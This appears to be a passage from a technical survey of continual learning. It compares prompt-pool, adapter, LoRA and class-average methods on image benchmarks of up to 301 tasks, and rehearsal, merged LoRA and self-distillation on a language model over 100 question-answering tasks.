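Prompt-pool methods can produce nearly identical prompts for different classes, which Park and colleagues call prompt collapse. They gave L2P, DualPrompt, CODA-Prompt and a later method, VQ-Prompt, images from different classes across ten ImageNet-R tasks, and compared the prompts that each method produced. Almost all pairs had a cosine similarity of 1.0, meaning that the prompts pointed in practically the same direction. Enlarging the pool did not help, as CODA-Prompt's prompts were still nearly identical with 100, 150 or 200 components.

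Gao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to prompts learning slowly. DualPrompt inserts its prompts into the attention layers, where they share attention with the image's tokens, and a prompt with a smaller share receives a weaker training signal. If there are ten prompt entries and 197 image tokens, and all receive equal attention, the prompt's share is about 5%. The classifier learns much faster and can fit the new task before the prompt has changed much. When Gao and colleagues compensated for the small share and added trainable scaling factors, the accuracy of one such prompt module within their own method rose from 69.2% to 72.1%.

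The evidence for collapse is mixed. Wang and colleagues showed DualPrompt's task prompts as well-separated clusters, but they used t-SNE, a mapping technique that preserves neighbourhoods better than distances and can separate points that are close together. Tu and colleagues describe the prompts of different tasks as roughly orthogonal because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces tend to be, but trained prompts are not random.

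Tu and colleagues' own swapping experiment is a stronger reason for doubt. Replacing the wrong prompt with the right one changed accuracy by 27 points, which could not have happened if all their prompts had the same effect. Their prompts were probably more specialised than those Gao and colleagues tested. Tu and colleagues also found that longer prompts in more layers raised accuracy when selection was good and lowered it when selection was poor. Selection errors therefore reduce accuracy more when prompts carry more task-specific information.

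To reduce collapse, Park and colleagues replace each fixed prompt with a probability distribution. For every image, the method mixes ten distributions, giving the most weight to those nearest the query, and draws the prompt from the mixture. This reduced the average similarity between prompts from 0.99 to 0.83 and raised accuracy from 77.6% to 80.4%. Adding random noise to ordinary prompts gave 77.8%, and penalizing similar prompts gave 78.1%, so diversity alone evidently explains little of the gain. Weighting the distributions equally at test time cut accuracy to 67.0%, so matching prompts to images matters in this method.

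### When the first task takes the pool

A shared pool can also fail while the model is still learning to select prompts. In *Exploring Continual Learning for Code Generation Models*, Yadav, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the language model CodeT5 on four programming tasks, one after another: writing Java code from a description, translating Java to C#, summarising code and fixing bugs. They tracked the keys of an L2P-style pool during training.

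At the start, the keys were spread evenly among the queries of all four tasks. By the end of the first task, most of them had moved to that task's queries, leaving almost none for the second. Training on the second task then moved some of them away and retrained the prompts attached to them, overwriting what the first task needed. The later tasks did the same to the tasks before them.

The researchers scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100:

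| Method | Average BLEU after four tasks |
|---|---|
| One shared prompt | 21.6 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 22.5 |
| Prompt pool | 22.8 |
| Prompt pool, keys assigned to tasks during training | 44.3 |
| Separate prompts, task identity given | 45.4 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model with rehearsal | 50.3 |

The ordinary pool did no better than fine-tuning with no protection against forgetting. It scored 78.7 on the last task and below 8 on each of the other three. Assigning keys to tasks, with a few shared between tasks, nearly doubled the average, even though the model still had to select from the whole pool at test time. These are single runs on four tasks, but the differences are large, and they are consistent with L2P losing 19 points when its diversity penalty was removed.

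Assigning keys to tasks leaves fewer prompts for each task as the sequence grows. A fixed pool of 100 prompts provides ten per task when there are ten tasks, but only one when there are a hundred. Separate prompts did slightly better than assigned keys, but Yadav and colleagues consider them impractical at large scale because their storage grows with every task.

### Better matching, shared prompts or no selection

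Researchers disagree on whether to repair selection or to stop relying on it. Tu and colleagues repair it. Their method, MQMK, computes a separate query for every task by running the backbone with that task's prompt attached, and it gives each class its own key. The score for task t is the best match between its query Q_t and any of its class keys:

$$S^t=\max_{j}\ \cos\big(Q_t,\,k_{t,j}\big)$$

MQMK selects the prompt of the highest-scoring task. On three image benchmarks of ten tasks each, selection accuracy in percent was:

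| Method | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 42.8 | 48.7 | 72.3 |
| One query, one key per task | 45.2 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| MQMK | 78.0 | 82.3 | 82.2 |

On ImageNet-R, MQMK's final accuracy was 8.2 points above that of the second method in the table. Its two changes, class keys and task queries, depend on each other. Class keys alone raised accuracy by 2.8 points, while task queries alone lowered it by 8.1. This is because a task's own prompt spreads its classes apart, so a single key represents them even less well.

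Selecting prompts as accurately as MQMK does is nearly as hard as classifying the image. Each of MQMK's keys belongs to a class, so the nearest key already predicts a class for the image. Using that prediction directly scored 72.3%, compared with 78.8% for the full method.

Computing a query for every task also takes longer as the sequence grows. With ten tasks, MQMK took 73 milliseconds per image running the queries one after another, compared with 15 for ordinary selection. At the same rate, a hundred tasks would take about 0.7 seconds. Running the queries in parallel took only 7 milliseconds, but the batch grows with the number of tasks. A variant that averages all the task prompts and computes a single query keeps the time constant, and it scored only 0.3 points lower on 20 tasks. MQMK's accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 79.6% with five tasks to 76.1% with 20. Tu and colleagues suspect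 this is because smaller tasks have too little data to train a good prompt.

Sharing prompts across tasks avoids the need to identify the task. Gao and colleagues trained a single prompt module on all ten tasks in turn, with a loss that compared only the current task's classes. It scored 69.0% on ImageNet-R, the same as DualPrompt, which uses ten sets of prompts and a selection step. On CIFAR-100 it scored 84.4% and DualPrompt scored 84.3%. Park and colleagues also avoid assigning prompts to tasks, by using a shared pool of distributions. Their method's accuracy on ImageNet-R fell only from 80.5% with five tasks to 79.0% with 20, while CODA-Prompt's fell from 76.5% to 72.4%.

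Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, make the case for dropping selection altogether. In their setting, each example appears only once and tasks blend into one another without announced boundaries. On CIFAR-100 they compared three arrangements:

| Prompts per layer | Selection | Trainable parameters | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
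| 10 | By nearest key | 560,000 | 82.1% |
| 10 | Random | 553,000 | 81.9% |
| 1 | None | 138,000 | 82.4% |

The differences in accuracy are well within the variation between runs, so the learned keys did no better than random choice. The prompts L2P selected also showed no clear relation to the class of the image. Park, Lee and Lee therefore kept one prompt in each layer and worked on the classifier instead. Early classes tend to end up with smaller classifier weights, which lowers their scores, so their method ignores the size of the weights and compares only directions. It also excludes classes absent from the current batch when computing the loss. It beat the best earlier method by 6.6 points on CIFAR-100.

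This setting is the least favourable for selection because the learner is never told the current task and cannot assign a key to it. MQMK's matching may still help when task boundaries are available. Together with Gao and colleagues' comparison, though, the result makes a single shared prompt the baseline that any pool should beat. Ordinary pools have barely beaten it on similar tasks, such as groups of image classes. But on tasks as different as code translation and bug fixing, one shared prompt lost nearly everything it had learned, and separate prompts were clearly better.

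### Adapters and LoRA in place of prompts

The advantage of prompt methods may have less to do with prompts than with how slowly they learn. Gao and colleagues tested this by putting prompts, adapters and LoRA into the same framework, which they call LAE:

1. At the start of each later task, LAE trains only the classifier and keeps the small module frozen. On ImageNet-R this lasts for 30 of the 50 passes over the data.
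2. It then trains the module and the classifier together.
3. A second copy of the module follows the first as a slow moving average, keeping 99.99% of its old value at each training step.
4. At test time, the model makes one prediction with each copy and uses the more confident one.

These are the final accuracies on ImageNet-R, in percent:

| Module | Plain sequential training, 10 tasks | LAE, 10 tasks | LAE, 20 tasks |
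|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts (length 20) | 69.0 | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Adapter (size 5) | 61.6 | 72.7 | 69.7 |
| LoRA (rank 5) | 60.8 | 72.0 | 68.9 |

In plain sequential training, prompts were over seven points more accurate than adapters and LoRA, which learn new tasks faster but also overwrite old ones faster. Once LAE controlled the learning speed, the differences fell within the margin of error, and all three beat DualPrompt, which scored 69.0% on ten tasks and 66.6% on 20. For a larger adapter, the speed control alone raised accuracy from 57.1% to 70.3%, and LAE's moving average and combined predictions together added about two more points. Unlike prompts, adapters also work in networks without attention layers.

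LAE has no selection step and does not grow as tasks are added, but its moving average gradually dilutes early tasks. With about 500 training steps per task, the module from the first task still makes up roughly 64% of the average after ten tasks, but less than 1% after a hundred. Later modules start from earlier ones, so they may retain some of what the first one learned. Gao and colleagues did not test LAE on more than 20 tasks because they lacked a large dataset that did not overlap with the backbone's training data.

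## Image classification compared over 10 to 301 tasks

Most continual learning tests on images stop at about 20 tasks because the usual datasets have too few classes to divide further. Dividing CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks leaves one class in each, and ImageNet overlaps with the data used to train many backbones. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* introduced CaRE and a dataset large enough for 301 tasks, and compared twelve methods on that dataset. All twelve start from the same pretrained backbone, which can already distinguish many kinds of objects. Judging them requires a control that learns almost nothing during the sequence, to measure how much of the accuracy comes from the backbone.

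### Class averages as a control

The simplest control never trains the backbone. It passes each training image x through the frozen network, which produces a feature vector φ(x), and stores one average per class:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{x\in \text{class } c}\varphi(x),\qquad \hat y(x)=\arg\max_c\ \cos\big(\varphi(x),\mu_c\big)$$

Here n_c is the number of training images in class c. A test image gets the label of the class whose average is most similar in direction to the image's features. For a backbone of width 768, the averages for 1,000 classes take 768,000 numbers, less than 1% of the size of the network. *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues, 2023) cites Zhou and colleagues' finding that this procedure outperforms both L2P and DualPrompt. Dziadzio and colleagues conclude that much of the strength of such methods comes from the backbone.

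Task boundaries have no effect on the averages. The average for flamingos depends only on the flamingo images and on φ, which never changes, so it is the same whether flamingos arrive in task 1 or task 87, and whichever classes share their task. A learner that sees 1,000 classes in ten tasks ends up with the same 1,000 averages as one that sees them in 300 tasks, in any order, and the two make identical predictions on every test image.

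This holds for final accuracy on a fixed set of classes. Average incremental accuracy can still vary, because dividing the classes differently changes the intermediate stages. If a longer sequence brings in new classes, final accuracy usually falls, because each image has more class averages it could be wrongly matched to.

APER trains an adapter only on the first task, freezes it, and computes class averages from the adapted features. The features therefore depend on which classes came first, but not on later tasks.

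RanPAC (McDonnell et al., 2023) improves the classifier instead. Assigning an image to the class with the nearest average weights all features equally, including those that vary a lot within each class. Suppose class A has its average at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 2), and within both classes the first feature has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has one of 0.5. An image at (4, 0) is 4 units from A's average and 2 from B's, so the nearest average is B's. But the image is only 0.4 standard deviations from A's average and 4 from B's, so A is far more likely.

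To take this spread into account, RanPAC first expands each feature vector with a fixed random matrix and a nonlinear function into a longer vector h, typically with 10,000 entries. It then keeps two running sums over all training examples and solves for the classifier's weights:

$$G=\sum h h^{\top},\qquad C=\sum h\,y^{\top},\qquad W=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}C$$

The vector y has a 1 in the position of the true class and zeros elsewhere, so each column of C is the sum of one class's features. G records how the features vary together, which is why researchers call the method second-order. The small constant λ keeps the solution stable. Addition gives the same total in any order, so for a fixed λ the weights do not depend on how the tasks divide the data. G contains 100 million numbers, slightly more than the backbone does, but its size does not grow with the number of tasks or classes.

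The CaRE paper did not test RanPAC, but it did test FeCAM on short sequences. FeCAM, which also accounts for the spread of each class, beat APER by 4.6 points on ImageNet-R with ten tasks and by 6.7 with 20, but lost to it by 3.2 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. So second-order statistics help on only some datasets.

The number of tasks also has little effect on training-free methods in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. *SAILS* (2026) describes one such method, whose results stayed consistent when its developers added classes one or two at a time, while existing methods got considerably worse as the number of steps grew.

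### ImageNet-R divided into 10, 20 and 50 tasks

ImageNet-R contains paintings, sketches and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, so the backbone knows most of the objects but not the style of the pictures. CaRE's developers divided it into 10 tasks of 20 classes, 20 tasks of ten and 50 tasks of four. These are some of the final accuracies, in percent:

| Method | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
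|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 69.8 | 55.8 | 63.5 |
| CODA-Prompt | 72.3 | 64.7 | 57.6 |
| APER | 68.0 | 64.3 | 64.8 |
| SEMA | 77.8 | 69.6 | 59.3 |
| MoAL | 79.3 | 76.9 | 52.3 |
| TUNA | 79.4 | 77.5 | 75.5 |
| CaRE | 80.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 |

MoAL and TUNA are 0.1 points apart at ten tasks but 23 points apart at 50, so MoAL's decline could not be predicted from the ten-task result. APER's accuracy drops from 68.0 at ten tasks to 64.3 at 20, then changes little up to 50. The drop cannot come from later tasks disturbing earlier ones, because APER adapts only on the first task, which had 20 classes in the ten-task sequence and ten in the 20-task sequence.

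Over ten tasks, the control beat only one of the 16 other methods tested, DualPrompt, but over 50 tasks it beat five of 11. CaRE stayed more than 12 points ahead of the control at every number of tasks, which shows that adapting to these pictures after the first task helps considerably.

L2P's rise from 55.8% to 63.5% is hard to explain by the number of tasks, and some other entries in the same results look like copying errors. EASE and MOS have the same average accuracy (81.74%) and the same final accuracy (76.17%) on ImageNet-R with ten tasks. TUNA has the same two accuracies on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks as with 20, and so does SEMA on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from unusual angles. Gaps of a few points in the short-sequence results therefore mean little, although a copying error could not explain MoAL's fall of 27 points.

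### OmniBenchmark-1K

The new collection, OmniBenchmark-1K, has 1,000 classes from 21 areas such as birds, foods and activities. Its developers drew them from an existing dataset that excludes duplicates of ImageNet-21K, the backbone's training data. They kept only classes with at least 100 training images and sampled roughly equal numbers from each area. The collection has 168,720 training images (100 to 411 per class) and 19,849 test images (17 to 20 per class).

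The four sequences cut these classes into 100 tasks of ten, 200 tasks of five, or a first task of 100 followed by 150 tasks of six or 300 of three. Every method trained for 20 passes over each task's data, so the total amount of training was about the same in all four sequences. These are the final accuracies, in percent:

| Method | 100 equal tasks | 200 equal tasks | 151 tasks, large first | 301 tasks, large first |
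|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 48.9 | 45.3 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| DualPrompt | 49.5 | 45.6 | 12.9 | 9.3 |
| CODA-Prompt | 51.8 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| SEMA | 34.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | 33.0 |
| MoAL | 41.6 | 27.0 | 33.5 | 19.3 |
| EASE | 53.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 59.5 |
| SSIAT | 63.5 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 56.3 |
| TUNA | 60.0 | 59.1 | 62.8 | 62.2 |
| APER | 62.2 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| MIN | 63.6 | 62.5 | 60.3 | 59.6 |
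| MOS | 64.3 | 63.5 | 65.2 | 64.4 |
| CaRE | 68.3 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |

The figures for MOS at 151 tasks and for MIN and CaRE at 301 come from an online summary of *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts*.

APER's results confirm that class averages do not depend on how the classes are divided into tasks. Its final accuracy was 62.99% at both 151 and 301 tasks. Both sequences start with the same 100 classes, so APER trained the same adapter and stored the same averages. Its average incremental accuracy differed slightly, at 72.10% and 72.08%, because the longer sequence has more intermediate stages. Adapting to 100 classes instead of five in the first task raised final accuracy by only 1.5 points, so most of APER's accuracy on these photographs seems to come from the backbone.

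Only four methods beat this control at 100 tasks (SSIAT, MIN, MOS and CaRE), three did at 200, and only MOS and CaRE did at 151 and 301. The other methods trained on hundreds more tasks and ended up with a worse classifier than one that stopped learning after the first. MOS beat APER by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but on ObjectNet with 50 tasks it scored 49.0% and APER scored 56.2%.

CaRE, which chooses and mixes several task-specific adapters for each image, led APER by 6.0, 5.9, 6.0 and 5.5 points. This nearly constant lead is the clearest sign that CaRE copes with longer sequences. However, APER learned nothing after the first task, so everything CaRE learned after that task added only about six points.

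### Why a large first task ruins L2P

Sequence length alone does not predict L2P's accuracy. Its accuracy fell 3.6 points when the number of equal tasks rose from 100 to 200, but it scored only 10.5% on the 151-task sequence.

Its scores are almost exactly what a model would get if it recognised the first 100 classes and nothing else. Those classes make up a tenth of the final test, so a model that labelled 90% of their images correctly and got every other image wrong would end at 9.0%. Its accuracy would be higher at the earlier stages, when the first 100 classes make up more of the test. Over all 301 stages, its average incremental accuracy would be

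$$0.9\times\frac{1}{301}\sum_{k=0}^{300}\frac{100}{100+3k}\approx 23.1\%$$

L2P's reported figures for this sequence are 9.0% and 23.1%, and DualPrompt's are 9.3% and 23.4%. The agreement suggests, but does not prove, that both methods kept the first task and failed to learn the rest. Choosing the wrong prompt, which becomes more common as tasks accumulate, would have reduced accuracy on equal tasks as well.

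The classifier is a more likely cause. Gao and colleagues note that methods of this kind usually train with a loss that compares only the current task's classes. The scores of three new classes therefore need not be on the same scale as those of the first 100. The scales may come out similar when all tasks are the same size, because each group of classes gets similar training, but they could differ when the first task has 33 times as many classes as later ones. CaRE also compares only the current task's classes during training, but it scores each class by the cosine between two vectors, which keeps all classes on the same scale. CaRE's developers did not test this explanation, and L2P might recover with a different classifier.

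### Steep declines and misleading averages

SEMA and MoAL decline steeply for other reasons. SEMA fell from 34.0% to 20.0% between 100 and 200 equal tasks, which is consistent with the failure of its single widening router. With a large first task, it stayed at 33% to 34%. MoAL remained competitive for about the first 20 tasks and then dropped sharply. Its least-squares classifier is similar to RanPAC's, but it keeps changing its adapter. Sums computed with older features may fit the newer features less and less well, a problem that APER avoids by freezing its adapter. MoAL's step for correcting this drift is evidently not enough over a hundred tasks.

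Much of this damage doesn't show up in average incremental accuracy. At 100 tasks, MoAL had a higher average than L2P (63.3% against 60.9%) but a lower final accuracy (41.6% against 48.9%). EASE's average of 65.0% was less than two points above MoAL's, but its final accuracy was 12 points higher.

Some methods improved as the sequence grew longer. EASE, for example, rose from 54.8% at 151 tasks to 59.5% at 301. The CaRE paper does not explain why.

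### One shared model over 100 tasks

The long-sequence comparison leaves out InfLoRA and SD-LoRA, which both combine the LoRA updates of all tasks into one model. CaRE's developers explain that some methods could not run at these lengths because of incompatible code, unstable training or excessive computation, without saying which reason applied to which method. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE*, a later study from the same Hong Kong group, ran both on the 100-task sequence:

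| Method | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 50 tasks | OmniBenchmark-1K, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfLoRA | 75.7 | 62.6 | 27.0 |
| SD-LoRA | 77.3 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| APER | 68.0 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| CLARE | 79.7 | 76.5 | 66.9 |

Both LoRA methods beat the control over ten tasks but scored less than half its accuracy over 100. SD-LoRA's accuracy also varied widely across three class orders, averaging 13.3% with a standard deviation of 12.8 points, so at least one run must have ended below 6%. The scores do not show whether InfLoRA ran out of free directions or failed in another way.

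CLARE, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, also keeps a single model, but it limits how many weights each task may change. All tasks share one adapter of about 1.2 million weights. For each new task, CLARE proceeds in four steps:

1. It trains all the adapter weights that no earlier task has claimed for five passes over the data, with a penalty on the total size of the changes. Most weights then barely move.
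2. It ranks the free weights by how far they moved and selects the top 5%.
3. It resets the adapter to its state before step 1 and trains only the selected weights, for 20 passes and without the penalty.
4. It freezes those weights for good. They remain active for every later input.

This resembles PackNet, but CLARE uses all the weights for every image, so it doesn't need the task label at test time. After t tasks, 0.95^t of the adapter remains free, which is 60% after ten tasks and 0.6% after 100. The first task can change about 59,000 weights and the hundredth fewer than 400. By the end of the sequence, CLARE is almost frozen, like APER, but it has learned from many tasks.

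Fu and colleagues changed parts of CLARE and repeated two of the tests. The last column shows how little a short sequence can say about a design choice:

| Version | OmniBenchmark-1K, 100 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.9% | 79.7% |
| Equal share of the whole adapter for every task | 53.2% | 79.6% |
| Random choice of free weights | 61.2% | 79.2% |

Equal shares of 5% force tasks to reuse one another's weights, since 100 tasks would use every weight five times on average. Over ten tasks, neither change lowered accuracy by more than half a point. Over 100 tasks, the random choice dropped CLARE below APER. Letting each task take 10% of the free weights instead of 5% also lowered final accuracy, to 59.3%. At that rate, only about 35 free weights remain by the hundredth task.

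CaRE scored 68.3% on the same 100 tasks, 1.4 points more than CLARE, but it added 91 million parameters. On ImageNet-R with 50 tasks, the difference was half a point. A mixture of a hundred adapters was therefore only slightly more accurate than a single adapter with a strict budget, at least on sequences of this length. But CLARE's budget is nearly used up by then, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that much longer sequences would leave almost no capacity for new tasks. They suggest freezing the adapter once it is full and starting another, but they did not test this. CaRE held its accuracy up to 301 tasks.

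### How firm the ranking is

The developers of the winning method ran the whole comparison, with one class order and one backbone for most of it. They varied both only in the 100-task sequence. Their results for three other class orders and for a second version of the backbone, with weights from ImageNet-1K, were as follows, in percent:

| Method | Usual order | Three other orders, mean ± standard deviation | Second backbone |
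|---|---|---|---|
| CaRE | 68.3 | 68.1 ± 0.2 | 67.6 |
| MOS | 64.3 | 65.6 ± 0.9 | 64.2 |
| MIN | 63.6 | 63.8 ± 0.2 | 60.7 |
| SSIAT | 63.5 | 63.1 ± 0.4 | 63.7 |
| APER | 62.2 | 62.5 ± 0.2 | 60.2 |
| TUNA | 60.0 | 58.8 ± 1.0 | 61.7 |

CaRE stayed first in every case, but its lead over MOS shrank from 4.0 points to 2.5 in the other orders. The ranking below it was less stable. With the second backbone, MIN fell from third place to fifth, behind SSIAT and TUNA. APER varied as little as CaRE did across orders, as expected, because the order affects APER only through its first task.

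Three or four orders are a tiny sample. According to *The Lie of the Average* (2025), the number of ways to divide N classes among K tasks of M classes each is

$$\frac{N!}{(M!)^{K}}$$

This formula gives 90 possible sequences for six classes in three tasks, and a number with more than 1,900 digits for 1,000 classes in 100 tasks. The CaRE paper tests one order for the sequences of 151, 200 and 301 tasks.

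Tuning adds more uncertainty. CaRE's developers used each baseline's official code but gave all methods the same training settings, so a method that needed different settings for a 100-class first task did not get them. Li and colleagues, who built the LibContinual library, warn that differences in implementation and tuning make it hard to tell whether a gain comes from the method itself. For example, the Hong Kong group reports EASE's final accuracy on ImageNet-R with 20 tasks as 70.6% in the CaRE study and 74.6% in the CLARE study. Most other baselines have identical scores in the two studies to two decimal places, so CLARE's tables do not independently confirm CaRE's.

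The long comparison also has no weight penalties and no rehearsal. All twelve methods build on a pretrained backbone and keep no old images.

### An independent test over 500 tasks

Dziadzio and colleagues, working independently of the Hong Kong group, tested several of the missing families on a much longer sequence from Infinite dSprites, a program that draws random two-dimensional shapes. Each task adds ten new shapes, so a sequence of 500 tasks has 5,000 classes. The program draws each shape at five sizes, five orientations, and five horizontal and five vertical positions, for 625 images per shape. Unlike the sequences of OmniBenchmark-1K, these grow by adding new classes.

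They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network of modest size, until it converged on each task, with no help from pretraining:

- Accuracy with EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and Learning without Forgetting (which penalises changes in the network's outputs) deteriorated rapidly after only ten tasks.
- Rehearsal lasted longer. With a buffer of 20,000 images, accuracy began to fall after a few dozen tasks and had dropped considerably by the end, even though rehearsal used twice as much computation as the other methods. The buffer then held about four images per class.
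- For L2P they used a pretrained vision transformer with 86 million parameters and stopped at 100 tasks because of the cost. Its accuracy was below 60% after the first task alone and fell quickly from there.

L2P's poor start matters for interpreting the results on photographs, because a backbone trained on photographs has features that suit photographs but do not separate abstract shapes well. Class averages from the same frozen features would still not depend on how the classes are divided into tasks, but their accuracy could be low from the first task. Dziadzio and colleagues conclude that all major types of continual learning method break down on this benchmark. Their main experiments support this for weight penalties, rehearsal and prompts. Those experiments did not include a method with separate parameters for each task, which the researchers consider impractical over hundreds of tasks,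 or the long-sequence adapter methods, which did not yet exist.

The method that worked in their test stores one reference image of each shape in a standard size, position and orientation. A network learns only to estimate how an input differs from that standard form, so that the method can undo the difference and find the nearest reference image. Every shape can be moved, turned and resized in the same ways, so each task trains the network on the same problem and accuracy improves over the sequence. After 200 tasks, the researchers added 1,000 new shapes with one reference image each and no further training. The method correctly classified 93% of the test images of new shapes while keeping the references for the 2,000 old ones.

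Like the class averages, the reference images are a separate record for each class that later training cannot overwrite. But the method gets much more help than any of its competitors. During training, it receives the exact size, position and orientation of every shape, and the program supplies perfect reference images. Dziadzio and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and acknowledge that photographs come with neither these exact measurements nor perfect reference images.

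## Language models and reinforcement learning compared over 100 tasks

Image benchmarks measure whether a model can still recognise old classes. Two studies from 2026 ran sequences of up to 100 tasks in other domains. In one, a language model memorises answers without being told which task each question comes from. In the other, agents cook in a series of kitchens and know which kitchen they are in. Several methods work only when the model knows which task it is doing.

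### One hundred tasks of questions and answers

Zhang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, trained the language model Qwen3-4B on 100 tasks in a row, without stored examples and without task labels at test time. Every task has the same question-and-answer format, so the setting is domain-incremental. They built three streams:

- Symbol-QA pairs random six-character keys with random four-character values, so no answer follows from any other.
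- LLM-QA asks about invented people, places and things. Each task has its own topic, such as fictional lighthouses and their keepers.
- Real-QA takes 5,000 questions from ten public collections. The researchers kept only questions that the model had failed to answer in five attempts.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model on each task with ten passes over the data, then tested it on all the questions so far, worded exactly as in training.

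They switched four mechanisms on and off independently and ran all 16 combinations with three random seeds each. Two of the mechanisms are Synaptic Intelligence and generative rehearsal. The third is self-distillation, which *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines as training a model to match a teacher that is the same model, often an earlier version of it. Here the teacher is the model as it stood after the previous task. If q is the teacher's distribution over the next word and p the student's, the extra loss is

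$$L_{\text{distil}}=\tau^2\;\text{mean}\big[\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]$$

where KL measures the difference between the two distributions and the temperature τ, set to 5, flattens both so that unlikely words count for more. Rehearsal makes a similar comparison, but on generated text that resembles the old tasks. Self-distillation makes it on the new task's own text, so it needs no old data at all.

The fourth mechanism is merged LoRA. The ordinary approach, shared LoRA, trains the same pair of thin matrices on every task. Merged LoRA adds each finished update to the main weights and then starts a fresh pair:

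$$\text{shared: } W_t=W_0+\rho B_tA_t,\qquad \text{merged: } W_t=W_{t-1}+\rho B_tA_t$$

Neither needs more storage as tasks accumulate. With all four mechanisms on, the model minimises

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{new}}+w\,L_{\text{replay}}+L_{\text{distil}}+\sum_i\Omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

where the last term is the Synaptic Intelligence penalty on the LoRA entries θ, and w is 0.5 or 0.75 depending on the stream.

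These are some of the final accuracies after 100 tasks, in percent. The last column is the plain average of the other three:

| Mechanisms | Symbol-QA | LLM-QA | Real-QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Merged LoRA | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Self-distillation | 3.3 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Rehearsal | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
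| Rehearsal, merged LoRA | 16.6 | 32.4 | 48.2 | 32.4 |
| Rehearsal, merged LoRA, self-distillation | 23.2 | 33.0 | 39.0 | 31.7 |
| Rehearsal, merged LoRA, Synaptic Intelligence | 15.7 | 41.2 | 54.8 | 37.2 |
| All four | 18.5 | 41.8 | 44.3 | 34.9 |

Even plain fine-tuning scored 96% to 98% on each task just after training on it, so nearly all the differences between methods come from forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues call the combination of all four their best method because it is the only one that ranks in the top three on every stream. Its average of 34.9% is 28 times that of plain fine-tuning, but leaving out self-distillation raises it to 37.2%. Combining only rehearsal and merging gives 32.4%. The standard deviation across seeds was as high as 10 points for some of these combinations, so their order is uncertain.

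### How long a memory lasts

Final accuracy mixes recent and old tasks. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues grouped the accuracy matrix by age, the number of tasks learned since. The half-life is the first age at which average accuracy falls below half of its starting value:

| Method | Symbol-QA | LLM-QA | Real-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1 task | 1 task | 2 tasks |
| Rehearsal, the best single mechanism | 4 | 6 | 11 |
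| All four mechanisms | 19 | 32 | 32 |
| Best combination for each stream | 19 | 32 | 44 |

Every curve was still falling after 100 tasks. If a model forgets at a constant rate, a half-life of 32 tasks means it loses about 2.1% of what remains with each new task. That rate predicts an average of 41% over 100 tasks, close to the 41.8% measured on LLM-QA. The total retained would level off at about 47 tasks' worth of answers however long the stream ran, so the share retained would drop to about 16% after 300 tasks. A longer half-life would raise this limit but not remove it.

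Forgetting can also be severe over a few tasks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught a language model 3,000 facts in six tasks. Without rehearsal, the model kept 19.3% of its initial recall on the first task. When half of each new task's training material came from earlier tasks, the model kept 84.8%. But its average recall over all the facts was 31.0%, compared with 61.2% for joint training, because the old material took up half of a fixed training budget and the model learned the new facts less well. Zhang and colleagues instead added a batch of rehearsal to every batch of new data, which preserved learning of the new material but roughly doubled the data processed at each step.

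### Why rehearsal and merging need each other

On Real-QA, rehearsal alone added 11.2 points to plain fine-tuning and merging alone added 2.7. Together they added 46.9, more than three times the sum of their separate gains. The combined gain was also more than three times the sum on LLM-QA (31.0 points against 7.7) and Symbol-QA (15.6 against 3.9).

The full experiment shows whether this depends on the other mechanisms. The next table gives the change in final accuracy from switching on one mechanism, in percentage points, calculated from the study's main effects and interactions. Each figure averages over the settings of the two remaining mechanisms:

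| Mechanism added | Condition | Symbol-QA | LLM-QA | Real-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged LoRA | without rehearsal | +2.3 | +5.5 | +8.9 |
| Merged LoRA | with rehearsal | +9.4 | +24.4 | +32.2 |
| Self-distillation | without rehearsal | +5.8 | +8.5 | +14.0 |
| Self-distillation | with rehearsal | +5.5 | +1.6 | −6.7 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | without merging | +3.4 | +5.9 | +6.1 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | with merging | −2.7 | +5.6 | +6.5 |

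Merging helps roughly four times as much when rehearsal is on. A likely reason is that rehearsal puts the old answers into the loss, which then penalizes updates that damage them, while merging gives each update more ways to avoid that damage. With shared LoRA, the total change to a weight matrix never exceeds rank 32, and every new task has to change the same LoRA matrices that hold all the earlier ones. With merged LoRA, the total change can reach a much higher rank, up to full rank. Without rehearsal, the loss doesn't include old tasks, so this extra freedom is of little use.

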